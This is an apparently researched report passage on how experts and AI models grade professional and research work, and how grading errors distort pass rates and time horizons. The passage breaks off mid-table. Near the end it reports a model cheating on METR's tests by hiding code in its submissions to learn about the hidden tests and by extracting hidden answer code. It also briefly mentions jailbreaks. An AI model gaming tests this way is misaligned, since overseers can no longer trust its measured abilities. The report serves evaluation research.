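A preference also combines qualities that a client may want to judge separately. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first and did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 ranked second and did especially well on accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. An investor who mainly wanted the right figure might reasonably have preferred GPT-5.

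Graders could fix much of this by also saying whether they would send each deliverable to the client as it stands. This would add little time, since they have already spent an hour or more with the files.

### Judging against a bar

METR uses a test of this kind to judge how well models design new AI evaluations, a task that has no answer key. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models' abilities in AI research and development, reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

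Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The two statements are compatible if a design can clear the bar without being useful. A competent design could still not be worth running, for instance because it measures something METR already knows. On this reading, the models have improved considerably but haven't yet produced a design that the staff would want to use.

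This kind of standard exists mainly in the graders' minds, which makes progress hard to measure. If METR's researchers expect more from a design this year than last year, the models will seem to improve more slowly than they do. Mixing some of last year's designs, unlabelled, into this year's batch would show whether the standard had changed. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

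Written comments can be more useful than the verdict. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Those details would help a developer more than a verdict that the model did worse than a human researcher.

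### Researchers who discussed their verdicts

Experts who disagree can discuss their judgments and reconsider them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how much this helps, using AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them.

Working alone, four researchers scored each question's proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised her own scores afterward. The scores imply preferences between proposals. For example, a researcher who gave one proposal a 4 and another a 2 prefers the first.

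Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a good choice, because a researcher who had just been persuaded by her partner would agree with him. The table shows the results for proposals that answer the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
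|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers' verdicts agreed 53% of the time. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, so one researcher's verdict was almost useless for predicting another's. The paper mainly compares that 53% with the 68% agreement among strongly confident verdicts after discussion. Discussion alone didn't produce the rise, since agreement across all verdicts fell slightly. Each pair of researchers may have moved towards its own shared view, which wouldn't necessarily bring it closer to the other pair's.

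The case for discussion therefore depends on the strongly confident verdicts, where agreement rose from 59% to 68%. There were only 76 such comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers instead averaged each strongly confident score with the partner's score from before the discussion, agreement was 57%. This suggests that discussion adds something that averaging doesn't, but the result is based on even fewer comparisons.

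In the first round, the researchers had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal, whereas GDPval's graders took more than an hour per comparison. Some of the researchers also judged proposals outside their own area of AI safety. Specialists with more time might have agreed more often from the start.

In a separate comparison, without a discussion stage or confidence ratings, researchers chose between model-written proposals and reworded human ones. The model's proposals won about half the time, but the graders also agreed with each other only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise. A win rate is hard to interpret without the agreement rate, because graders choosing at random would also pick the model's proposals about half the time, however good or bad the proposals were. The result therefore doesn't show that the model matched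 human researchers.

### What the filters remove

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated 77% agreement between researchers. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Among proposals for the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 19 comparisons, so they added pairs of proposals written for different questions, where the same rule raised agreement from 64% to 79%. Finally, they let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs.

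For most of the added pairs, no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore took, for each proposal, the score of one randomly chosen researcher from the other discussion pair, and treated the proposal with the higher score as the preferred one. They also report the more usual measure, which counts only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. Agreement by that measure is 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualify. However, agreement is about 70% on the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four most frequent proposals.

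These filters remove most of the hard cases. Only 18% of the verdicts after discussion were strongly confident, and among proposals for different questions, the two-point rule discarded 84% of the remaining comparisons. In the pairs that were kept, at least one researcher saw a large difference in quality and felt sure about it. The 77% agreement applies only to these pairs, not to research proposals in general. Someone choosing between two promising projects usually faces a close decision of the kind the filters removed.

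Filtering still makes sense for a benchmark, because a model's score against experts' verdicts barely measures its judgment if the experts agree about as often as coin tosses. The team also filtered by one researcher's confidence and scores, not by whether the others agreed with her. Keeping only the pairs that everyone agreed on would have guaranteed 100% agreement. Instead, the other researchers sided with the benchmark's label on 63 pairs, opposed it on 16 and split evenly on 6. Their scores showed no preference on the other 7.

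The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The model clearly fell short of the researchers even on these easier cases. We don't know how it would compare on close decisions, because the researchers don't provide a usable standard for those.

### Why experts disagree, and what to do about it

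Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and looked for the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. The table groups their seven categories and adds invented examples from the furniture maker's valuation. An AI model sorted the disagreements, so the shares are rough.

| Cause | Share | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work | 32% | One expert overlooks the insurer's letter | Show both the same passage or document, then ask again |
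| Different standards | 26% | One includes the building in the price and the other doesn't | Ask the client to choose, or give a verdict for each standard |
| Different expectations about facts | 23% | One expects the landlord to renew the lease and the other doesn't | Ask for probabilities and look for evidence |
| Other | 19% | | |

Discussion helps most when an expert has misread something. An expert who overlooked the insurer's letter will usually change her verdict once a colleague points to it. Extra graders also help, as long as they don't all overlook the same thing. If each has an independent 10% chance of missing the letter, a majority of three graders will miss it only 2.8% of the time. Each expert should still write down a verdict before the discussion, as the researchers had them do here. Otherwise a confident or senior colleague may settle the matter before anyone notices the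 disagreement. When both experts find the text confusing, the author should rewrite it, and the confusion may itself be a reason to send the work back.

Adding more graders doesn't resolve a difference in standards. If three of five experts leave the building out of the price, the vote shows only which reading is more common among those five. Averaging is worse, because a memo that one expert scores 5 and another scores 1 gets a 3, which neither expert thinks is right. Whether to include the building is the investor's decision, and once she has made it, the experts may agree on the memo. If nobody can ask her, the grader can report that the memo is acceptable for a purchase without the building but not for one with it.

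Disagreement between experts can have more than one cause. In one of the recorded discussions, two researchers compared proposals about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. One ranked a proposal first because it was a simple first step, and said she hadn't seen any papers on the subject. The other cited earlier research, thought the proposal lacked novelty, and preferred a different one. After they talked, she scored the two proposals equally, while he kept his ranking. He could tell her about the earlier research, but they had different standards for how much novelty should count, and they agreed to disagree about that.

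When experts expect different things to happen, making them give only a verdict hides useful information. Suppose the furniture maker is worth 4.4 million euros if the landlord renews the lease and 3.2 million if he doesn't. An expert who puts the chance of renewal at 80% will value the company at 4.16 million, and one who puts it at 50% will value it at 3.8 million. They may disagree about whether a valuation of 4.2 million is correct, but their probabilities show that the whole 360,000-euro gap between their own valuations comes from how likely they think renewal is. The investor can ask the landlord whether he plans to renew.

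Often nobody can tell the grader which expert is right. The researchers' disagreements of this type were about questions such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. An experiment might settle some of them, but a grader who has to decide now can only check whether the proposal acknowledges the uncertainty and would help to reduce it. The researchers also recommend giving each expert proposals from her own narrower field, where her expectations are more likely to rest on evidence.

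### Whether "correct" still means anything

If informed experts still disagree after discussing the work, one possible conclusion is that there is no correct answer. Another is that there is one and that some of the experts are wrong. The agreement rate can't decide between them. Suppose each pair of proposals does have a right answer, each researcher finds it with probability a, and their errors are independent. Two researchers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

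agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If researchers agree 53% of the time, each would be right about 62% of the time, and if they agree 77% of the time, each would be right about 87% of the time. On these assumptions, even a perfect judge would match the labels in *TASTE* only 87% of the time, because the other labels would be wrong. But 53% is also close to the agreement we would expect if quality were entirely a matter of personal preference.

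Other results in *TASTE* suggest that the researchers' judgements reflect more than personal preference. When one researcher scored two proposals further apart, researchers outside her discussion were more likely to agree with her about which was better. Her scores couldn't have predicted their choices unless they shared some standard, at least for large differences. This doesn't prove that the standard is right, especially as all ten researchers came through two organisations.

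For much professional work, "correct" has a clear meaning once the specification is complete. The furniture maker has one value with its building and another without it, so the specification has to include or exclude the building. A question about the future also has an answer, but until that answer is known, a grader can judge only whether the stated confidence fits the evidence. A memo that treats the lease renewal as certain fails that check.

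Acceptance by the client or by most experts doesn't make work correct. The investor might accept a valuation that includes the insurance payout, but she would call it wrong when the money failed to arrive the next year. Most experts could accept the same valuation if they overlooked the letter.

Philosophical arguments are a harder case because no later event will show which of them are good. In its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test of conceptual reasoning on which models did less well than people. Baig and colleagues describe LMCA as using expert ratings of arguments for which no ground truth is accessible. On a test scored against such ratings, doing less well than people means predicting the experts' ratings less accurately than other people do. That is informative if the ratings reflect good reasoning,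 but a model with an unusual and sound objection would lose points for it.

Experts can often reject work more confidently than they can rank it. Two philosophers who disagree about an argument's conclusion can both see when the argument contradicts itself or misstates the view it attacks. Two valuation experts may never agree on whether 4.1 or 4.4 million euros is the better figure, but both would reject a valuation that included the same income twice. For such work, "correct" describes a range of acceptable results, with fairly clear cases outside it. A grader can then pass anything within the range without knowing which result is best.

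A benchmark can keep contested cases if its scoring doesn't treat one expert's preference as the correct answer. In *TASTE*, the other researchers opposed the label on 16 pairs, and a model that sides with this majority loses a point on each. The models already give a probability that each proposal is preferred, but Baig and colleagues reduce it to a choice between the two. An evaluator could instead compare that probability with the share of experts who prefer each proposal. If the experts were evenly split, a model that answered 50% would then score better than one that answered 95%.

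## AI models as graders

Experts need about a year of working time to grade one AI model on GDPval. A model grader can make the same comparisons much faster and more cheaply, and benchmarks such as *EverydayBench*, *Odysseys* and *OfficeTown* already rely on model graders. How far a model can replace an expert depends on what it judges and what information it gets.

### What a model grader receives and returns

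A model grader receives the task, the finished work, usually a rubric and sometimes a reference solution. For the memo about Anna's condo, the grader might get her question, the memo and the criterion "warns Anna that the exclusion lapses around the end of August 2027". It returns "met" or "not met", often with a short explanation. Other graders return a score on a scale or pick the better of two deliverables.

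Researchers measure a model grader's accuracy by comparing its judgments with people's judgments of the same work. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* for 2,458 checks, each of a single criterion, using research reports and the logs of coding agents. In one simplified example, a user asks an agent to paste a secret key into the chat. The agent's hidden instructions forbid this and also tell it not to mention the rule. The agent refuses but mentions the rule. A model grader wrongly judged that the agent had kept its instructions hidden, because the agent was right to refuse.

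The researchers score graders by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria marked "met" + share of unmet criteria marked "not met")

A grader that passes everything gets 50% on this measure, however much of the work is good. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7% and the human annotators averaged 94.5%. On coding logs, which were about seven times as long, the best model scored 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the final labels started from the annotators' labels. The annotators were trained labellers, not necessarily experts in the subject. The researchers had also removed vague or subjective criteria. The study is good evidence that a model can check a concrete criterion about as well as a trained person.

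Model graders agree with experts more closely in some studies than in others. *ClawTrack* (2026) used a model to grade individual steps of agents' work. The grader's kappa with experienced professionals was 0.85, close to the 0.87 among the professionals. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, the average kappa between a model grader and three legal experts was 0.59.

Studies also differ in what they compare model graders with. The average kappa of 0.60 in *LH-Bench*, for instance, measures how well three model graders agreed with each other, not with an expert. In *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96. Matching one expert is therefore very different from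 matching a panel. Nagl also finds that studies of model graders rarely report how well their human graders agreed.

### Reading the work or inspecting it

A grader that reads only the furniture maker's valuation memo can check whether the memo contradicts itself, but it can't verify a claim that all the large receipts came from customers. If it could also open the bank statements, it could find the payment from the insurer.

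*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to tools helps AI graders. It used 516 recorded runs of agents on 155 tasks, which involved searching the web, changing files and databases, and editing office documents. Some graders only read the record of a run. Others could also search the web on search tasks and, on the others, explore a copy of the computer as the agent had left it.

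The benchmark scores graders by F1, which combines the share of passed runs that really succeeded (precision) with the share of successful runs that the grader passed (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. If half the runs were successes, a grader that passed every run would score 67%, so some graders that only read the record did poorly.

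The gain depended on the type of work. For GPT-5 mini, it was 31 points on slide presentations but less than 2 on databases. This is probably because a grader can tell little about how a slide turned out from a list of mouse clicks, while database commands show exactly what they change. Letting the grader take more steps also improved its scores, but more reasoning before each step didn't reliably help.

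Tools can't fully make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% by reading alone, more than GPT-5 mini did with tools. Shi and colleagues mostly used tasks whose results could be verified from files or web pages. Their experiment shows that access to evidence makes a grader more accurate, but not that it gives the grader an expert's sense of which evidence to look for.

### Why 66% agreement can hide different errors

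OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to build an automated grader for GDPval's side-by-side comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. For example, it had no internet access and could run only Python code.

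A gap of five points sounds small. But if nobody calls a tie, the formula applied to *TASTE*'s researchers, which assumes a right answer and independent errors, implies that GDPval's experts are each right about 82% of the time. For a model grader that is right with probability m, the same reasoning gives:

0.82 × m + 0.18 × (1 − m) = 0.66

The solution is m = 0.75, so the grader would be wrong in 25% of comparisons. An expert would be wrong in 18%, which means the grader would make over a third more errors than the expert.

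The difference grows when an evaluator combines several verdicts. A majority of three experts with independent errors would be wrong less than 9% of the time. If the model grader makes the same mistakes every time, a majority of three runs would still be wrong in 25% of comparisons.

The two percentages also don't show which comparisons the disagreements are about. Experts may disagree mostly about close cases, where either verdict does little harm, while the grader's errors could include every valuation that counts the insurance payout as yearly income. To find out, an evaluator could look at the deliverables on which all three experts agreed but the grader disagreed with them.

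OpenAI found that the grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. Some of that drop is to be expected, since human experts also agree less about work by strong models. But the grader came closest to the human level of agreement on other companies' models, which fits earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark on responding to computer break-ins, however, none of three model graders from different companies gave noticeably higher scores to its own company's models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

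### One rubric or separate criteria

An evaluator can give a model grader the whole rubric at once or ask about each criterion separately. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, compared the two methods on work that experts had already scored. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' scores on average, as a percentage of the scale.

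| Work | Whole rubric | Split into criteria |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| AI models' replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| Written answers in biology | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Logs of agents trying to order DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% |

Using the whole rubric worked better on all four, although the difference on the essays is negligible. Splitting the rubric sometimes helped weaker models. On the biology answers, for instance, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

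RAND's headline figure, a reduction in errors of 9 to 25 percentage points with the whole-rubric method, measures the advantage of a better model, because it comes from comparisons with older or smaller models that also received the whole rubric. The evidence against splitting the rubric comes from comparisons like those in the table.

The results conflict with the case for fine-grained rubrics less than they seem to. The expert-written biology rubrics already listed up to 22 specific items per question, and GPT-4.1 did well when it read the whole list at once. For the essays and the replies to harmful requests, an AI model had broken a general scale into smaller criteria, and the researchers had set the weights using artificial examples. That changed the standard as well as how the grader applied it.

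Studies disagree on whether a grader should judge criteria separately or together. In *Odysseys*, a grader that judged each criterion separately agreed much better with people than one that gave a single verdict. Peng and colleagues found that on coding logs, every model they tested became less accurate when it had to check four or five criteria at once, often by ten points or more. On research reports, grouping made little difference. The studies may disagree because people judged each criterion separately in *Odysseys* and in Peng and colleagues' study, whereas RAND's experts gave each log or essay one overall score. A grader may do best when it works the same way as the people who set the standard, but nobody has tested this directly.

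Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded 48 biology answers. The model's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance. RAND estimates that the model cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders, or less than a four-hundredth as much as graders paid at an online platform's rates.

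This is a good reason to stop paying non-experts for such grading. It is little help in deciding whether to replace experts, because the study used their scores as the standard and didn't test how closely another expert would have matched them. All the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may handle long lists of criteria differently.

### A grader that studies the code first

In *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI had a model write the criteria as well. The model first explores the project's code, then writes a weighted list of criteria for judging a proposed code change. They cover whether the change edits the right files, meets the stated requirements, avoids shortcuts such as disabling tests, and will run. A separate model checks each proposed change against the list without running any tests.

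The researchers tried this on SWE-bench Verified by generating 16 changes for each issue and using the rubric to choose one. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the changes, the chosen one passed the benchmark's tests on 54.2% of issues. The next-best method they list, a model trained to classify changes as good or bad, reached 50.2%. When a weaker model wrote the changes, the figures were 40.6% and 37.1%.

Studying the code made the criteria more specific. A rubric based on the issue alone might require a change to "touch the right code path", while one written after exploring the project names the file and the behaviour to preserve. But when the researchers removed the rubric-writing model's access to the code, the success rate fell by only 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's changes and 4.0 points for the weaker model's. Much of the benefit must come from what the rubric-writing model already knows or can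 work out from the issue. It may remember some of the original fixes, since leading models have seen parts of this benchmark in training.

Some changes that had passed the tests also got low rubric scores. Scale judged the criticisms substantive in 54% of these cases, for instance because the change hid a symptom without fixing its cause. Many of the other criticisms were about missing details that weren't necessary, repeated each other or didn't match what the tests required. A low rubric score is therefore a good reason for a maintainer to review a change, but not to reject it automatically.

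This method suits code because a project's files record many of its conventions. The furniture maker's folder doesn't include the return that buyers expect from a small manufacturer, so a model that read every file would still need to know it already or look it up elsewhere.

### Approving weak research

Judging a research plan requires knowledge that isn't in the plan. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models whether proposed experiments could properly test their hypotheses. The 1,099 proposals came from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The team removed the results and labelled each proposal sound or weak based on the soundness scores ICLR's reviewers had given the paper.

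On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the weak ones. Of the 1,099 proposals, 42% were weak. About 37% of the proposals a model approved would still be weak, so a researcher could learn very little from its approval.

Telling the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong didn't solve the problem. They then approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but rejected 64% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been the most balanced model under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal.

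The reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so their scores might reflect problems that weren't visible in the proposals. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given. The models still approved 65% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so we don't know how often a second expert would have approved those proposals too.

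Letting a grader search the scientific literature helped only a little. On the proposals where the researchers could compare the methods, a grader with search still approved 66% of the weak ones at its best setting. The models could detect some methodological flaws. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Subtler flaws, such as a comparison that leaves out the strongest existing method, are harder to recognise.

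Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used two of the newest to grade research ideas. GPT-6 Astra gave one set of proposals an average of 4.18 out of 5 for importance, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same set 3.26. Soundness scores mainly tracked how detailed the description was, and they rose when a short summary was expanded into a full plan with the same central idea. Some of that rise may be fair, since a full plan states more of its assumptions. But a researcher who saw only the score couldn't tell whether it was higher because the experiment was better or because the description was longer.

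### Shared blind spots

GPT-6 Astra never mentioned Anna's deadline. If it graded a memo that omitted the deadline, with only Anna's question to go on, it would probably pass the memo. The main difficulty with using models to check models is that a grader is likely to miss an error if it lacks the same knowledge the worker lacked.

Some mistakes happen even when a model has the knowledge to avoid them. If a model copied 440,000 as 44,000, another run of the same model might well notice, because it knows how to compare two numbers. Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it. For example, multiplying two proposed factors of RSA-896 to check them is much easier than finding them. Blind spots matter most for omissions and for judgments about what is important.

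In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for graders that make different mistakes from one another. They compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The graded texts were mostly essays, chatbot replies and other fairly short pieces. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the model graders agreed with each other more than with the human scores. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

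Some of these shared "errors" may reflect a different standard. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and the language models all gave lower scores than people did, perhaps because the people followed unwritten conventions. Either way, the mismatch is a problem for a client who wants work that meets those conventions.

Peng and colleagues report much less overlap, with three leading models sharing only 16% to 21% of their errors. But if overlap means the items both graders got wrong as a share of the items at least one got wrong, two graders that each made independent errors on 10% of items would have an overlap of only about 5%. The models' errors are therefore still related, though apparently less so when the criteria are concrete.

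An expert rubric is the most direct remedy because it supplies the knowledge the grader lacks, such as Anna's deadline. Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to bring model graders closer to human ones.

A rubric can also settle how much an omission matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai law exam answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive provision. Two AI graders noticed the omission but still called the reasoning acceptable. One human examiner gave the answer minimal credit, while another accepted it. All four graders had the relevant fact, but someone still had to decide whether the citation was essential.

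Reference solutions help in a similar way, but they also have gaps. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while graders that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out. Tools let a grader check facts for itself, but a grader with more information can still miss a flaw, as the literature search in *SoundnessBench* showed.

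A stronger grader may know things that the worker doesn't, but no stronger grader is available when the work comes from the strongest model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Rao and Callison-Burch tried passing a cheap grader's uncertain verdicts to more expensive models. This improved accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even with the best possible cut-off for "uncertain".

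Adding more model graders helps only with some errors. Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same model removes much of the random variation, but not the mistakes the model makes every time. Looking for contradictions between several models has the same limit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models don't contradict each other when they all make the same consistent error.

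### Which expert tasks models could take over

Models are best suited to checking concrete criteria that an expert has already written. Once an expert has listed the deadline, the tax rule and the required calculation, a model can look for them in 500 memos. A model with tools could also trace figures to their source files, which takes people a lot of time and often needs little judgment once someone has decided which figures matter.

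Models could also help decide which work an expert should see. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the graders that returned probabilities were usually less confident when they were wrong. Sending the cases they were unsure about to another model mainly saved money rather than improving accuracy, because both models tended to make the same errors. Sending those cases to an expert might improve accuracy more, but the expert still wouldn't see the mistakes the grader was confident about, so the expert should also review a random sample of the work the grader passed.

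Little evidence so far supports letting models decide alone whether a research plan is sound or what belongs in the rubric for high-stakes advice. Even the best model barely did better than guessing on *TASTE*'s pairs of research proposals. For law exams, Nagl considers the evidence good enough to use rubric-based model graders for benchmarks, for feedback to students, and for assisting an examiner who still reads every answer.

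To show convincingly that a model can replace expert graders, researchers would have to test it on the same kind of work it will judge. Several experts should grade a sample without seeing the model's verdicts, and false passes and false rejections should be reported separately. The sample should include good work with an essential point removed, such as Anna's deadline, and sound work that takes an unusual approach. Nagl found no study that tested graders of legal answers on defensible alternatives, or on errors that follow from an earlier mistake, which are common in long tasks.

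Such a test takes many hours of expert time. To be 95% confident that a grader passes fewer than 5% of unacceptable deliverables, an evaluator would need to see it reject 59 out of 59, because a grader that passes 5% of them would have about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of rejecting all 59. At the 109 minutes that GDPval's experts took to judge a task for the first time, one expert would need about 107 hours to confirm that all 59 were unacceptable, not counting the time spent finding them. Evaluators would also have to repeat the test when they changed the grader or when newer models began making subtler mistakes. A developer who needs thousands of verdicts can justify this work, but the furniture maker's investor would do better to pay a second analyst.

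## How grading errors distort pass rates and time horizons

Suppose an AI agent values 100 small companies and a grader passes 69 of the valuations. The agent's true success rate is 69% only if the grader makes no mistakes or its mistakes cancel out. An evaluator who knows how often the grader passes bad valuations and fails good ones can estimate how many are acceptable.

### From true success to the observed pass rate

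Let p be the share of the work that is acceptable, r the share of acceptable work that the grader rejects, and f the share of unacceptable work that it passes. The observed pass rate q is then

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

The first term counts the good work that passes and the second counts the bad work that passes.

Suppose a grader rejects 5% of acceptable valuations (r) and passes 30% of bad ones (f). If 60 of the 100 valuations are acceptable, it passes, on average, 57 of them and 12 of the 40 bad ones, so the pass rate is 69%. If only 10 are acceptable, it passes an average of 9.5 of them and 27 of the 90 bad ones, so the pass rate is 36.5%, and about three quarters of those passes are false.

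| True success rate | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 3% |
| 60% | 69% | 17% |
| 30% | 49.5% | 42% |
| 10% | 36.5% | 74% |
| 0% | 30% | 100% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. Its passes become less trustworthy down the table only because more of the work it grades is bad. Agents fail most often on the hardest tasks, so false passes distort those results most.

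With these error rates, the observed and true rates are equal at f / (r + f), or about 86%. The observed rate is too low above that point and too high below it. Errors also make improvements look smaller. When an agent's true success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, its observed pass rate rises only from 36.5% to 43%.

### Correcting the pass rate

Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (1 − r − f)

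For the pass rate of 36.5%, this is (0.365 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 10%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for an imperfect test when they estimate how many people have a disease.

The correction fails if the grader's verdicts don't depend on whether the work is correct. For example, a grader that tosses a coin has r = f = 50%, so the denominator is zero. The formula can also give an impossible answer. A pass rate of 27% would give an estimated success rate of about −5%, which would mean that the sample was too small or that the 30% value for f was too high for those tasks.

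On hard tasks, the accuracy of the corrected pass rate depends almost entirely on the estimate of f. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 10% and the evaluator assumes f is 30% when it is actually 33%. She will observe a pass rate of 39.2% and correct it to 14%. If instead her estimate of r is off by three points, her corrected figure is 9.5%, close to the true rate. On easy tasks, r matters more.

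To measure f, experts have to find unacceptable work and see how much of it the grader passed. If they find 50 unacceptable valuations and the grader passed 15 of them, the estimate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. For an agent that succeeds about 10% of the time, that margin alone makes the corrected success rate uncertain by about 18 points, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the agent never succeeds.

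The share of bad work that a grader passes, f, may be higher on long tasks than on short ones. A bad answer to a short task may be obviously broken, while a bad valuation may be a finished memo with one fatal mistake in the accounts. Suppose the grader passes 5% of bad work on short tasks and 30% on long ones, and rejects 5% of good work on both. An evaluator who used the short-task rates to correct a pass rate of 36.5% on long tasks would report a success rate of 35% when the true rate was 10%. The rate of false rejections can also change with length, because long tasks usually have more criteria for the grader to misjudge. Experts therefore need to review a sample at each task length, even though reviewing only short tasks would cost less.

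The sample should include rejected work as well as passed work. Experts who saw only the passes would learn that 74% of them were false, but not how much good work the grader had rejected. With random samples of both, the evaluator can skip the formula. If 26% of the 36.5 passes are good and 0.8% of the 63.5 rejections are good, there are about 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 acceptable valuations in every 100. The formula is more useful for applying the same error rates to another agent, but then she has to assume that agent's mistakes are as easy to catch as the first agent's.

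### Where the errors enter a time horizon

METR calculates time horizons from pass/fail verdicts, so a grading error changes the data behind the estimate. A stricter standard can also change the estimate substantially. Using project maintainers' verdicts cut one model's horizon from about 50 minutes to about 8.

METR chooses each AI model's 50% horizon, h, and the steepness of its curve, β, to make the observed results most likely. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks count for less individually, so that one family can't dominate. As METR explains in an analysis of its modelling choices, the fitted curve also gives the horizon at any other success rate s:

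horizon at s = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

At s = 50% the term in brackets is 1 and the horizon is h. At s = 80% the term is 1/4, so the horizon is shorter. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is in the range Kwa and colleagues found, β is about 0.86.

Suppose a model's true 50% horizon is 4 hours and the grader has the same error rates as before. The observed pass rate is then 50% on tasks where the true success rate is only (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 31%. On this curve, those tasks take about 10 hours, so the measured horizon is two and a half times the true one. The 80% horizon changes much less, from 48 minutes to about 59. Fitting a curve to the observed results would give somewhat different figures, because the observed pass rate never drops below 30%, while the fitted curve always falls towards zero.

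False rejections on very short tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. The curve METR uses predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures there can make the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the model's record was now strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. METR presents the original failures as occasional slips by the model, but a faulty test that rejected good work would have the same effect.

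Running each task several times doesn't remove such errors. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentioned, it will reject the same good solution on every run. Whatever the cause, repeated runs do tend to end the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data, reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less evidence than one run each of eight different tasks.

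### One model with three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

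The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
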